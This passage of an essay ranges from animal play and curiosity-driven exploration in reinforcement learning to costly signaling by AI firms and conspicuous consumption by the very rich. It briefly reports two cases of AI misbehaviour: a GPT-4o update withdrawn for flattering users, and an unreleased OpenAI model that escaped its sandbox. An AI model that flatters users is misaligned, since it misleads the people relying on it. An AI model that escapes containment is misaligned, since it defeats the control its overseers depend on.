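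Scarcity also doesn't seem to stop play altogether. *Play Behavior Varies with Age, Sex, and Socioecological Context* compares young wild orangutans at two sites. At one, they played together only a few minutes more per day when fruit was plentiful, and at the other the fruit supply made no difference. They kept playing at a low rate even through long shortages. These shortages show how animals adjust their behavior, but not whether selection over many generations would weaken their urge to play.

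### Why practice might be better than the real thing

The oldest explanation for play is that it is practice, as Karl Groos argued in the 1890s. One objection is that foraging is better practice for foraging and also provides food. *The practicality of practice* (Mallpress and Špinka, 2023) presents a model in which both points hold and young animals should still often play.

In the first version of the model, an animal divides its free time among foraging, play and rest, and must have stored enough energy by the time it matures. A session of foraging brings in 3.5 units of energy on average and uses 2, while a session of play uses 3 and brings in nothing. Foraging improves the animal's skill at avoiding predators 80% of the time, and play only 50%. But a complete beginner has a 0.5% chance of dying in each foraging session, compared with 0.02% in a session of play. Fifty sessions of foraging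 would kill about 18% of young animals, even allowing for their growing skill, while 50 sessions of play would kill 1%.

In the model, the best strategy is to spend all free time playing while the mother still provides food, and then mostly to forage. Play remains a substantial part of the strategy only if foraging is at least six times as dangerous as play for a beginner. The deaths of the fur seal pups make that doubtful for some species. In another version of the model, the animal needs mating skills that it can't learn by foraging. Play is then the only way to practice them, and the animal should play even if a session uses 14 units of energy.

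The model assumes that play teaches something, so it can't be used as evidence that play does. But it does suggest that play could persist in a tougher environment because beginners need somewhere safe to make mistakes.

### Training for the unexpected and sizing up others

Marek Špinka, Ruth Newberry and Marc Bekoff proposed in 2001 that play trains animals to handle surprises. Playing animals put themselves off balance or give up an advantage, and then have to recover. This would explain why play is so varied and why animals often make it harder than it has to be.

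The evidence comes mainly from rats. *From welfare indicator to welfare contributor* (St John Wallis, Mendl and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of rats that grew up alone and so could not play. As adults, they were slower to change their behavior when the rewards for two choices were swapped. An hour of social play a day partly prevented this. Because isolation deprives a rat of more than play, *Social play experience in juvenile rats is indispensable for appropriate socio-sexual behavior* (Marquardt, VanRyzin and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with a cage that prevented play without total isolation. The males later showed impaired social and sexual behavior, but the females did not.

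A field experiment on wild ground squirrels also found that play had an effect. In *Disruption of social play influences development of caution in juvenile ground squirrels*, Ryan, Kuan and Nunes interrupted some young squirrels whenever they played, by walking toward them until the play stopped. They disturbed a second group only when it was not playing and left a third alone. Squirrels in all three groups became warier of an approaching person as they grew, but those whose play had been interrupted did so less. This probably wasn't because they had become used to people, since the second group had been disturbed too. The study included 115 squirrels but only seven litters in each group, so chance differences between litters could have affected the result.

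Animals may also use play to learn how strong or reliable their companions are. Ryan and colleagues cite evidence of this in spotted hyenas and male African elephants. This is the one explanation of play that involves something like signaling, since a play fight lets each animal judge a quality it can't see directly. If animals had another reliable way to test strength, they would lose this reason to play but would still need practice.

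### Whether playful animals do better later

Sharpe (2005), in *Play and social relationships in the meerkat (Suricata suricatta)*, counted more than 30 proposed benefits of play and looked for several of them in the wild. She followed 45 pups from eight litters, and the pups spent about 3% of the day play fighting (*Meerkats At Play*, Natural History, 2007). Play fighting did not make them better fighters. The meerkats that eventually won a group's dominant breeding position had played no more, and no more successfully, than the littermates they defeated. More playful pups were no less aggressive, did not babysit more often and did not stay longer in the group. Meerkats that left home did not tend to leave with their favorite playmates.

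These results are strong evidence against several popular theories, at least for meerkats. Sharpe went further and concluded that play is unlikely to provide these benefits in any mammal and most likely serves to promote growth of the brain's cortex.

Evidence from bottlenose dolphins suggests that this conclusion was too broad. Adult males in Western Australia work together to herd females, and young males play at herding. Using 32 years of records, Holmes, Krützen and colleagues (2024) found in *Juvenile social play predicts adult reproductive success in male bottlenose dolphins* that males who had spent more time playing the herder fathered more offspring. The researchers interpret this as the result of practice, though healthier or better-connected males might both play more and breed more.

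Studies of other species have the same weakness. According to *The Role of Play in the Social Development of Grey Seal*, brown bear cubs that played more in their first summer were more likely to survive their first year. *The relationship between social play and developmental milestones*, a study of chimpanzees at Gombe in Tanzania, reports that infants that spent more time in social play traveled independently at a younger age. But good coordination may make it easier for an infant both to play and to travel independently. The experiments on rats and squirrels are better evidence about causes, but they measured behavior, not survival or number of offspring.

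### The value of trying something unknown

Practice and exploration both give something up now for a benefit later, so their value depends on how much time is left. Suppose a forager has a spot that yields 1 unit of food a turn. An untried spot has a 0.25 probability of yielding 3 units every turn and otherwise yields nothing, and one visit is enough to find out which.

The first visit yields 0.75 on average, so with one turn left, trying the new spot loses 0.25. With more turns left, the forager can stay if the spot is good and go back if it isn't. After the first visit she therefore expects 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.5 a turn. With *n* turns left,

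average gain from trying = 0.75 + 1.5(*n* − 1) − *n* = 0.5*n* − 0.75

| Turns left | Known spot only | Try the new spot first | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 6.75 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 10 | 14.25 | 4.25 |

Play is most common in young animals, perhaps partly because they have the most time to use what they learn.

Competition can make exploration less attractive, even for someone with many turns left. A forager who has no reserves and needs 1 unit every turn will starve three times out of four if she tries the new spot. A mother's milk protects young mammals from this risk, and savings can protect people, but many competitors in a world near subsistence would have neither.

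A rival may also do better by watching. With two turns left, the explorer expects 2.25 units. If the new spot has room for both, a rival who stays at the old spot for one turn, then moves to the new one only if the explorer succeeded, expects 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 units. Each would rather the other went first, so there may be too little exploration unless explorers can keep some of their finds.

### Curiosity as a reward for machines

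In reinforcement learning, a program acts by trial and error and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned it a reward. This works badly when rewards are rare, because a program that has never found one has nothing to repeat. Researchers therefore add an intrinsic reward, a bonus the program gets for exploring, whether or not it earns the task's own reward.

In an influential version from 2017, by Deepak Pathak and colleagues, the program predicts what it will observe next and earns a bonus when it is wrong. In its simplest form, the bonus is

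*r*ₜ = ‖*ŝ*ₜ₊₁ − *s*ₜ₊₁‖²

where *ŝ*ₜ₊₁ is the predicted observation, *s*ₜ₊₁ is the actual one, and the bars measure the distance between them. If the program predicts 2 and observes 5, it earns 9. Once it has learned to predict 4, it earns only 1, so it has a reason to move on to something less familiar.

Some things stay unpredictable however long a program studies them. Suppose a program can either watch a coin that shows 0 or 1 at random or work on a puzzle. Its best prediction for the coin is 0.5, which earns it 0.25 on every toss. The puzzle earns it 1 on the first attempt and half as much on each attempt as on the one before. By the fourth attempt it earns 0.125 from the puzzle, so it would earn more by watching the coin forever.

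One remedy is to reward the program for improving its predictions, because it then gets no reward for watching the coin. People seem to track something similar. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) cites 2021 work by Alexandr Ten and colleagues, who found that humans monitor their learning progress as they explore.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, changed what the program has to predict. They used a neural network with random, fixed settings, which turns each observation into a list of numbers, and trained a second network to reproduce its output. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) writes the bonus as

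*r*ₜ = ‖Φᵀ(*s*ₜ) − Φᴾ(*s*ₜ)‖²

where Φᵀ is the fixed network and Φᴾ the one that learns. The error is large for unfamiliar observations and shrinks as they recur. The coin is no longer a trap, because it has only two faces and the second network soon learns the right output for both. A screen of static could still be one, since each new pattern is unfamiliar.

With this bonus and no human demonstrations, Burda and colleagues' program beat the average human at Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are rare. But the method depends on good initial settings for the fixed network, and the bonus fades as the second network learns to generalize. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) proposes drawing the target from a random distribution to make the bonus more consistent.

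### Exploration by language models and agents

Recent work applies these ideas to language models. Developers now train these models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as math problems, and reward correct answers. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, explain that models trained this way often explore poorly, settling too early on a few ways of answering.

Dai and colleagues add two curiosity bonuses. One is for perplexity, which measures how unlikely the answer was by the model's own estimate. If the model gave each word a probability of one tenth, for example, the perplexity is 10. The other bonus is larger when several estimates of how well the model is doing disagree, which suggests that the situation is unfamiliar. Their mathematical analysis shows that the first bonus penalizes confident mistakes and encourages variety among correct answers. *Low-probability Tokens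 Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) makes a related case for preserving words that a model rarely chooses. *Guided-RLVR* (October 2026) proposes guiding the exploration.

Some intrinsic rewards encourage something other than curiosity. *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward* (2026) describes methods that reward a model for being certain, or for giving answers that agree in meaning. Developers use these methods because they improve performance when nobody can supply the correct answers.

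An agent can also use curiosity to decide when to look something up. In *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (2026), an agent that operates phone apps searches for outside information when it is uncertain in an unfamiliar app. It then writes a card about the app so it will be less uncertain next time. The same paper describes *WorldLLM* (2025), in which curiosity helps a language model form and test hypotheses about its surroundings.

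### How much of this competition would preserve

Competition should preserve some exploration, since a competitor who never tries anything new will miss better options. But competition may require far less exploration than people now enjoy. Suppose 1,000 copies of an AI system face the forager's choice with two turns left, and the new spot has room for all of them. If one copy tries the spot and shares what it learns, that copy loses 0.25 units on average in the first turn, and the group as a whole can expect to gain 500 units in the second. The other 999 have no reason to explore that spot. Animals can't share skills this way, so every young dolphin has to practice for itself.

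Competition could also favor play that teaches nothing. Mallpress and Špinka cite a model by Auerbach and colleagues in which frivolous play evolves because it uses up energy that rivals would otherwise get. This works only if rivals share a supply. An owner who burns her own fuel for fun takes nothing from a competitor with a separate source.

The exploration that survives may not look much like play. Llamazares-Martín and Palagi distinguish exploring an object from playing with it. An animal that finds a strange melon may explore it to learn whether it is food, or play with it by rolling it around and trying to balance on top. The phone agent's search is closer to exploration. Training for the unexpected would give competitors a reason to keep inventing difficulties like balancing on the melon, but AI systems could do this in simulation without their owners taking part.

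The explorer wouldn't have to enjoy it, either. Rats come to prefer places where they have played, which suggests that they find play pleasant. St John Wallis and colleagues describe the hypothesis that this pleasure rewards young animals for doing something that will benefit them only later. A competitor who can calculate the later benefit doesn't need the pleasure as an incentive. A curiosity bonus provides a similar incentive in training, but it is a number in a formula and isn't evidence that the machine enjoys anything.

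People whose AI systems explore for them could still play for pleasure. But if their play no longer teaches them anything useful, it will slow their growth, as the patron's display did.

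## Choosing partners without sex, from animals to AI firms

Play that no longer teaches the player anything would persist only if displaying it to others brought some benefit. Many of nature's showiest displays are aimed at potential mates. Bostrom's first doubt about the signaling reply was that an upload can copy itself, so it doesn't need to attract a mate.

An agent that does not reproduce sexually may still need partners. Several of the qualities that Bostrom says displays convey, such as having strong allies or owning resources, have little to do with good genes. His scenarios also involve constant choices. In one, uploads gradually stop doing their own arithmetic, talking and planning, and rent specialized modules for each task. Someone renting a module to manage her money would want to know whether it is competent and whose interests it serves. Bostrom imagines that such modules come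 with certificates, which may let buyers judge these hidden qualities without relying on displays.

*The Future of Sex*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, gives display a larger role. Minds that outlast any one task must keep deciding whom to work with next, share the results, and commit to deals they may later regret. They can learn about a complex mind by probing and testing it. Human courtship already includes ways to do all of this, such as flirting, testing, jealousy and attachment, and the post predicts that our descendants will adapt them to joint work.

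Copying would still reduce the number of minds worth signaling to. A thousand copies of one mind know how patient and honest the original was, so at first they have no reason to impress one another. Display would be useful mainly between lineages that can't inspect each other's minds.

### Biological markets

In 1994 the biologists Ronald Noë and Peter Hammerstein proposed that mate choice is one case of a biological market. In such a market, animals exchange goods or services, at least one side can choose among partners, and supply and demand affect the terms of the exchange even though animals can't sign contracts.

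The best-studied example is the cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish that eats parasites off larger fish, its clients. It would rather eat the clients' protective mucus, which harms them. Some clients live near a single cleaner, while others range over an area with several. The biologist Redouan Bshary and his colleagues found that cleaners tend to serve the wide-ranging clients first. If a cleaner bites one of these clients or keeps it waiting, the client usually goes to another cleaner next time. Clients with only one cleaner nearby can't switch, so they chase the cleaner when it bites them.

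Suppose a client would normally visit ten times, and each visit is worth 3 to an honest cleaner and 5 to one that bites. The honest cleaner gets 30 in total. The biting cleaner's total depends on how likely the client is to leave for good after each bite.

| Chance that the client leaves after a bite | Cheat's expected total | Honest cleaner's total |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 30 |
| 10% | 33 | 30 |
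| 20% | 22 | 30 |
| 100% | 5 | 30 |

Honesty becomes the better strategy for a cleaner once the chance that the client will leave exceeds about 12%. The client benefits from leaving only if it can reach another cleaner that bites less often.

Clients also learn by watching. In an experiment that Bshary and Alexandra Grutter published in 2006, clients spent more time near a cleaner they had seen cooperating, and cleaners cooperated more when a potential client could see them. The cleaner advertises by serving another client well. It forgoes eating some mucus, but it doesn't have to waste anything, and all its effort benefits a partner.

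### Competitive altruism and social selection

The biologist Gilbert Roberts extended this reasoning to generosity in 1998. He argued that if people choose partners partly for their generosity, they will compete to give more than their rivals, and he called this competitive altruism. Pat Barclay and Robb Willer tested the idea in 2007 with a game in which two players could give each other money while a third person watched. Players gave more when the observer could later choose one of them as a partner than when the observer only watched. Being observed raises generosity only modestly on its own. Observers also tended to choose the more generous player.

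How much help a candidate must promise depends on her closest rival. Suppose a partnership is worth 10 to whoever gets it, and candidates deliver the help they promise only if chosen. Each unit of help costs Ana 1. If she is the only candidate, she needs to promise almost nothing. If Ben also applies and each unit costs him 2, he can promise up to 5 units before he would lose by being chosen, so Ana must promise slightly more than 5. If Cleo applies and each unit costs her 1.25, she can promise up to 8, so Ana must promise slightly more than 8.

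Ana promises help in exchange for being chosen, and the chooser wants the help itself, so her promise is part of a trade rather than a signal. Her generosity to other people would be a signal if the chooser took it as evidence of how she treats partners. This works only if observers learn about her generosity and generous people stay generous after they are chosen. Otherwise a candidate could give lavishly until she was chosen and then stop.

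The biologist Mary Jane West-Eberhard argued in 1979 that competition for mates is one form of a broader social competition, and that this broader competition can produce extravagant traits in the same way. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse applied this idea to human kindness in 2007. In his account, people who prefer capable and generous partners get more help and so do better, which spreads the preference. People with those qualities can attract the best partners, so the qualities spread too. Both can escalate, as in runaway mate choice.

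In Fisher's version, even a slight disadvantage to being choosy can eliminate the preference. Nesse's version avoids this weakness because the benefits of a generous partner make up for the effort of finding one. But this protects only preferences for useful partners. If people prefer partners who write sonnets, and writing sonnets doesn't predict how a partner will behave, someone who ignores sonnets can choose just as well with less effort.

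Tim Tyler's video essay on mate choice gives another reason to be wary of such tastes. He sees mate choice as an early case of intelligent agents setting the criteria by which evolution selects, and he expects much more selection of this kind. Extravagant tastes do best where ordinary natural selection is weak, as on islands without predators. Tyler thinks humans are like birds on such an island, growing plumage that could prove fatal if predators arrive. Choosers can therefore sustain a display for a long time even if it doesn't help its bearers compete with outsiders who have different tastes or none.

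### Who chooses AI firms and models

AI companies already operate in a market of this kind. Customers choose which models to use, investors which shares to buy, researchers where to work, and governments and allied companies whom to trust. Many of them care how carefully a company trains and guards its models, but they can't easily see this from outside.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the Claude developer Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the company aims to make safety something AI companies compete on. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, explains how hiring helps. Many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is competitive altruism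 in which researchers do the choosing, and it depends on researchers having several good offers.

Candidates also have a reason to misreport their preferences. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but worries that a candidate may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic. The rejected company would then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits. Mowshowitz thinks the effects are usually good, but a company that discovered the error could safely drop the practice.

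Developers choose which version of an AI model to release, and users can often switch to another company's model in minutes. Neither group selects only for usefulness. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the updated model flattered users too much. It later attributed part of the problem to training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users liked the flattery, but it gave them no accurate information about the model. Their choices and those of developers could preserve charm or humor in the same way, whether or not anyone valued those traits for their own sake.

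### Four ways to pay for a promise

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner sorted the signals that governments and companies can send about AI into four kinds in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief from Georgetown University's research center CSET. They define a costly signal as a statement or action that will hurt the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it doesn't keep its word. The table pairs each kind with the closest measure that Anthropic announced in late November 2026.

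| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Example from CSET | Anthropic's nearest measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks a public promise | A public commitment to test models | A promise to extend a training delay if safety work falls short |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens next | Building test facilities | At least six weeks of training time |
| Installment costs | Repeatedly, in the future | Sustained verification of AI systems | A 14-day wait before using each new frontier model to improve later ones |
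| Reducible costs | At the start, with a chance to recover them | Designing more interpretable models | Moving staff to safety and security |

The kinds of costly signal differ in how well they reveal insincere companies. The penalty for breaking a promise falls only on companies that break it, and only if somebody notices. Sunk costs fall on sincere and insincere companies alike, so they separate the two only if insincere companies find them harder to bear or have less to gain.

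### What Anthropic's delay cost

The six-week pause applies to pretraining, the initial and largest stage of training a model. Amodei announced on November 30 that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes his reasons in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows human intentions and values. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, and he called six weeks very substantial given that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

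Others think Anthropic's lead may be smaller. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, published a day before the announcement, CA23 (2026) expected the company to end up with less than a month of lead to use for safety. If so, losing six full weeks could put it behind a competitor.

But Anthropic did not stop its research, so it probably lost much less than six weeks of progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the announced six weeks. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The shorter 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock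 (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

These estimates measure how much time the public gains, not what the company gives up. A late product could lose Anthropic a great deal of revenue even if dangerous capabilities arrived almost on schedule. The staff transfers are also part of what it gives up. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

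Anthropic may even have profited from the delay. Its shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose 15.9% that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Investors may have welcomed the caution, but Nolan notes that rumors of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated over the weekend, so the delay may have had little to do with the rise. Even if the delay was profitable, the signal could still be honest, provided that an insincere company wouldn't have profited too.

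### Who could read it, and who could copy it

A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked how anyone could tell whether this was "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and already planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training. Another reader replied that someone inside the company would expose such a public deception.

Suppose a reputation for caution is worth 10 to a company and a six-week delay costs 8 in lost business. A sincere company also values the safety work it does in that time at 3, so it comes out 5 ahead. An insincere company that was ready to start training gets nothing from the safety work but still comes out 2 ahead, so it copies the signal. An insincere company with no training run ready might lose only 1 by waiting and come out 9 ahead. Now suppose exposure would cost a faker 20. A chance of exposure above 10% would deter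 the company that was ready to train, but deterring the other would take a chance above 45%.

The signal therefore depends heavily on who can see inside the company. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that Anthropic had given them this access in September, so they may be able to learn whether a training run was ready. Customers and voters have to rely on what the evaluators report. Amodei concedes, in a passage Deutscher (2026) quotes in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts*, that without evaluators who have employee-like access, the public can hardly trust what AI companies say about their safety.

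Well-informed readers disagreed about the essay. Lifland called it a step in the right direction but wanted a pause in AI research, partly because it would show China that the United States was serious about a deal. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was scornful. He had compared Amodei's earlier proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour in fog near the Grand Canyon, but after reading about the 14-day wait, he changed the lower speed to 85.

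OpenAI matched the signal within hours. In *People must remain in control of the future*, its leaders called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people and wrote that OpenAI had taken a similar step with its next flagship model, according to Deutscher. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had also paused frontier training in August, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is waiting by choice or because it has to. The challenges for such signals listed in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) include how easily a company can send one without doing what it implies and how a signal's meaning changes with context.

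After OpenAI's response, a customer could no longer use an announced delay to tell the two companies apart, though this doesn't show that either was insincere. The result may still suit Amodei, since he wants rivals to copy responsible practices. But if a practice loses its value as a signal as it spreads through an industry, each company needs some other reason to keep it up.

### Where the comparison with animals fails

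Companies do not inherit tastes genetically, so inheritance doesn't tie preferences to displays as it does in Fisher's process. A researcher who prefers cautious employers doesn't produce more researchers like herself by joining one. A fashion for caution could still escalate, because companies can imitate one another and employees can carry habits between them, but a new chief executive could also end it quickly.

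Contracts and law can also replace trust. Unlike the clients of a cleaner fish, which can't promise not to bite, a business customer can write security requirements into a contract and sue if the supplier ignores them. When a court can enforce the terms, the customer has less need to infer the supplier's character from its sacrifices. Law helps less when the harm falls on people outside the contract or is too large for any company to repay, as with the harms at issue in Anthropic's delay.

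Some customers can also switch more easily than others. A user can leave within minutes, but a company that has built its business on one model may need months. People who have never bought anything from an AI company can't take their business elsewhere, however much its risks affect them. Protesters can try to get the attention of those who can. More than 100 gathered outside Anthropic's offices on the day its shares began trading.

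Finally, the choosers may care only about price and performance. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. A company that delays has to hope its caution attracts enough customers, recruits and investors to make up for those who leave for a faster rival. A patron of the arts is in a weaker position still. Her customers may care whether her AI systems are safe, but a cathedral is no evidence of that, and if paying for it raises her prices, they can buy from a rival who saved the money.

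## Conspicuous consumption among the very wealthy

A patron whose customers don't care about cathedrals might still want to impress other rich people. The tastes of the rich will matter more if AI shifts income from workers to owners, as Trammell and Patel predict, and wealth is already becoming more concentrated. The richest 1% of Americans held nearly 32% of household wealth in late 2025, according to InvestmentNews' *Fed data highlights deepening wealth divide as blue states target top earners* (2026). *How Much Tax Do US Billionaires Pay?* (Balkir, Saez and colleagues, 2025) calculates that the fortunes of roughly the 400 richest Americans grew from the equivalent of 2% of US GDP in 1982 to 20% in 2025. The AI boom has sped this up. *California Billionaires* (Boll, Saez and Zucman, 2026) found that the wealth of the state's billionaires rose 144% in the three years to the end of 2025.

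### Goods that only some people can have

In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), Veblen argued that people honor those who spend and look down on those who don't, because spending is evidence of wealth. Conspicuous consumption therefore needs an audience. People value a positional good for how it ranks against what others have. The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term in 1976 for things like secluded land and top jobs, which economic growth can't provide for everyone. Robert Frank later argued that people spend too much on goods that invite comparison and too little on the rest, such as savings and free time.

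The ideas of positional goods and conspicuous consumption overlap but are not the same. A collector who locks the world's finest stamp in a vault and tells nobody owns a positional good but isn't consuming conspicuously. An expensive car is conspicuous, though its owner may also enjoy driving it.

AI could make most goods abundant without satisfying the demand for positional goods, which people value for how they compare with what others own. Only one yacht can be the longest in the harbor, however cheap yachts become. If two neighbors own 30-meter yachts and automated shipyards let each replace his with a 60-meter yacht, neither gains status over the other.

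### When buyers pay more for the same thing

Rich people could advertise their wealth by buying more or better things. Paying extra for a handbag that is no better than a cheaper one seems a worse way to do it, since the extra money buys nothing but the signal. In *Veblen Effects in a Theory of Conspicuous Consumption*, Bagwell and Bernheim (1996) showed that whether people would still do this depends on the single-crossing property. Here the property means, roughly, that each extra purchase is less of a burden to a rich buyer than to someone pretending to be rich. It holds in Spence's model because studying is always less of a burden to able workers than to others.

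Suppose a watch costs $10,000, and being taken for rich is worth $60,000 to a rich person and $40,000 to a pretender. Each extra watch gives the rich person $6,000 worth of enjoyment and the pretender $2,000 worth, so buying one is a net loss of $4,000 for the rich person and $8,000 for the pretender. Five extra watches are just enough to deter the pretender, who would lose $40,000 on them, while the rich person loses only $20,000. Paying $40,000 too much for a single watch would also deter the pretender, but the rich person would lose the full $40,000.

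Now suppose she already has plenty of watches and would get only $1,000 worth of enjoyment from each additional one. Buying five more would leave her $45,000 worse off, so she would do better to overpay by $40,000. The single-crossing property fails here, and a luxury brand can sell her an ordinary watch for $50,000. Competitors can't attract her with a lower price, because a cheaper watch wouldn't deter pretenders. Bagwell and Bernheim show that luxury brands can then earn lasting profits while budget brands sell at cost.

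When a collector pays $50 million for a painting, the money passes to the seller and isn't destroyed. Its effect on the arts depends on who the seller is. If the seller is a living painter, the money the collector spent to look rich funds more art, but another collector may use it only to buy more shares.

### How the comparison group changes spending

People guess at a stranger's income partly from the group the stranger seems to belong to. Charles, Hurst and Roussanov (2009), in *Conspicuous Consumption and Race*, used this idea to explain spending differences among 49,363 American households between 1986 and 2002. Black and Hispanic households spent about 25% more on clothing, jewelry, personal care and cars than White households with similar long-run incomes, a difference of around $1,900 a year. To pay for this, they saved less and spent less on nearly everything else but housing.

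Different tastes could explain this, but so could signaling. Suppose three people in a group earn $50,000, $60,000 and $70,000. The poorest has no one poorer to distinguish herself from, so she spends only the $2,000 on visible goods that she would spend without signaling. The other two each spend $1,000 more than the person earning just below them, so they spend $3,000 and $4,000. If someone who earns $40,000 joins the group and spends $2,000, each of the others has to spend $1,000 more than before. The person who earns $70,000 now spends $5,000, although her income hasn't changed and the group's average income has fallen.

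The data fit this prediction. Charles and colleagues compared people of the same race in different states. Where White people earned 10% more on average, a White household with a given income spent about 6% less on visible goods. For Black and Hispanic households, the same difference in their own group's average income went with about 4% less visible spending. Total spending on less visible things didn't follow this pattern. Once the researchers took the average income of each household's group into account, nearly all of the difference between races disappeared. They couldn't rule out that people with particular spending habits had chosen to live in particular states.

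Billionaires are a group that everyone knows is rich, and magazines publish estimates of their fortunes. If the model applies to them, an expensive car adds almost nothing to what others already believe about their wealth, so they would need some other reason to buy one.

### What the richest Americans give, save and spend

Tax records provide good data on one kind of spending, gifts to charity. Balkir and colleagues found that the top 400 gave away 0.6% of their wealth a year in 2018–20, or 11% of their economic income, which includes their share of company profits even when the company keeps the money. The economist David Splinter disputes how the study measures income. Among other objections, he argues in Marginal Revolution's *David Splinter on how much tax billionaires pay* (2025) that some families spread their wealth over several tax returns, so the 11% figure is uncertain.

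The 11% figure is close to the tenth of her return that the patron spent on display, but it is a share of economic income, which leaves out rising share prices. California's billionaires became about 30% richer each year from 2023 to 2025, and gifts worth 0.6% of wealth would be 2% of such a gain. The relevant measure for competition between owners is the share of wealth given away. If a donor gave away 0.6% of her wealth a year and was otherwise identical to a rival who gave nothing, her share of their combined wealth would fall from 50% to about 35% in a century.

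Lifetime giving is also modest. In a Forbes count that Graphic Online reprinted, the 400 richest Americans had given away the equivalent of 4.6% of their wealth, and 40% of them had given less than 1%. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk, World's Richest Man, Has Donated Just 0.06% of His Fortune* reports that by February 2026, 17 of the 25 biggest donors had given away more than 10%, but Warren Buffett was the only one of the 12 richest Americans who had. A table in ProPakistani (2026) puts Buffett's gifts at $68.3 billion, or 32% of the combined total of his wealth and those gifts. By the same measure, the other eleven had together given about 1.1%.

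These percentages compare past gifts with current share prices, so a stock boom makes a donor look less generous even if she gives as much as before. Some of the eleven may also plan to give more later. Still, a large gift doesn't show that the donor is among the very richest, since only 19 of the 50 biggest American donors of 2025 were on the Forbes 400 list, according to Fortune (2026).

*How Much Do Unrealized Gains and Borrowing Reduce the Income Taxes* (Fox and Liscow, 2024) estimates that the wealthiest 1% of households consume less than their taxable income, even if gifts to family and charity count as consumption. They mostly save the rest. Borrowing against their shares isn't their main way of paying for yachts. *The Rich's Real Tax Trick Isn't 'Buy, Borrow, Die'*, also by Fox and Liscow, puts the group's new borrowing at 1% to 2% of economic income a year, while gains on unsold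 assets were 20 to 40 times larger than that borrowing.

Economists disagree about how unusual this saving is. Llanes, Thompson and Volz (2025), in *Do the Rich Really Save More?*, found that among Americans aged 48 to 62, the top 2% of earners had wealth equal to 101% of their lifetime earnings, compared with about 25% for the bottom 60%. Excluding gains on assets they still held, the figures were 71% and 20%. Norwegian data suggest, however, that the wealthy become richer mainly because their assets rise in price, not because they save more of their income. Van Langenhove (2026), in *Saving Rate Heterogeneity across the Wealth Distribution in the United States*, argues that the usual method exaggerates differences in saving because it ignores people who move up or down the wealth distribution.

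Display may be a small expense for the very richest simply because their fortunes are so large. If someone with $100 billion buys a $500 million yacht every ten years and spends another $50 million a year to run it, she uses up 0.1% of her wealth annually. That is a sixth of the share of wealth that the top 400 give to charity. Paintings and houses may use up even less, since she can sell them. Some purchases that look like display also have other purposes. Boll and colleagues note that Mark Zuckerberg bought property in Florida while California was debating a tax on billionaires, which may mean he plans to move.

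### Whether wealth has become its own display

Fox and Liscow suggest several reasons why rich people consume so little. They may want to leave money to their heirs, they may have kept old habits, or they may get little from spending more. Wealth may also serve as a scorecard, an idea they take from the economist Christopher Carroll. If people compete over wealth itself, spending on art puts them at a disadvantage. For example, if two rivals have $100 billion and $98 billion and the richer one spends $3 billion on an opera house, she drops to second place.

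A ranking can also reward giving. Forbes now has a measure called True Net Worth, which tracks how much billionaires give away. Good Good Good's *Forbes announces 'True Net Worth' to track how much billionaires give away* describes a talk in which Randall Lane of Forbes said that people resent billionaires partly because billionaires do so little good with their money. If rich people care about this list as much as the old one, they could compete to give, though the largest gifts might not be the most useful.

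Control of a company may be another source of status, and owners lose some control when they sell shares to pay for art. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the founders of Google, sold no shares in its parent company Alphabet in 2019, 2020 or 2023, even though each man's share of its profits over those three years was about $10 billion. Status may not have been their reason, since American owners also avoid tax by not selling. Other founders sell a lot of stock, including Jeff Bezos, who sold about $20 billion of Amazon shares in 2020 and 2021.

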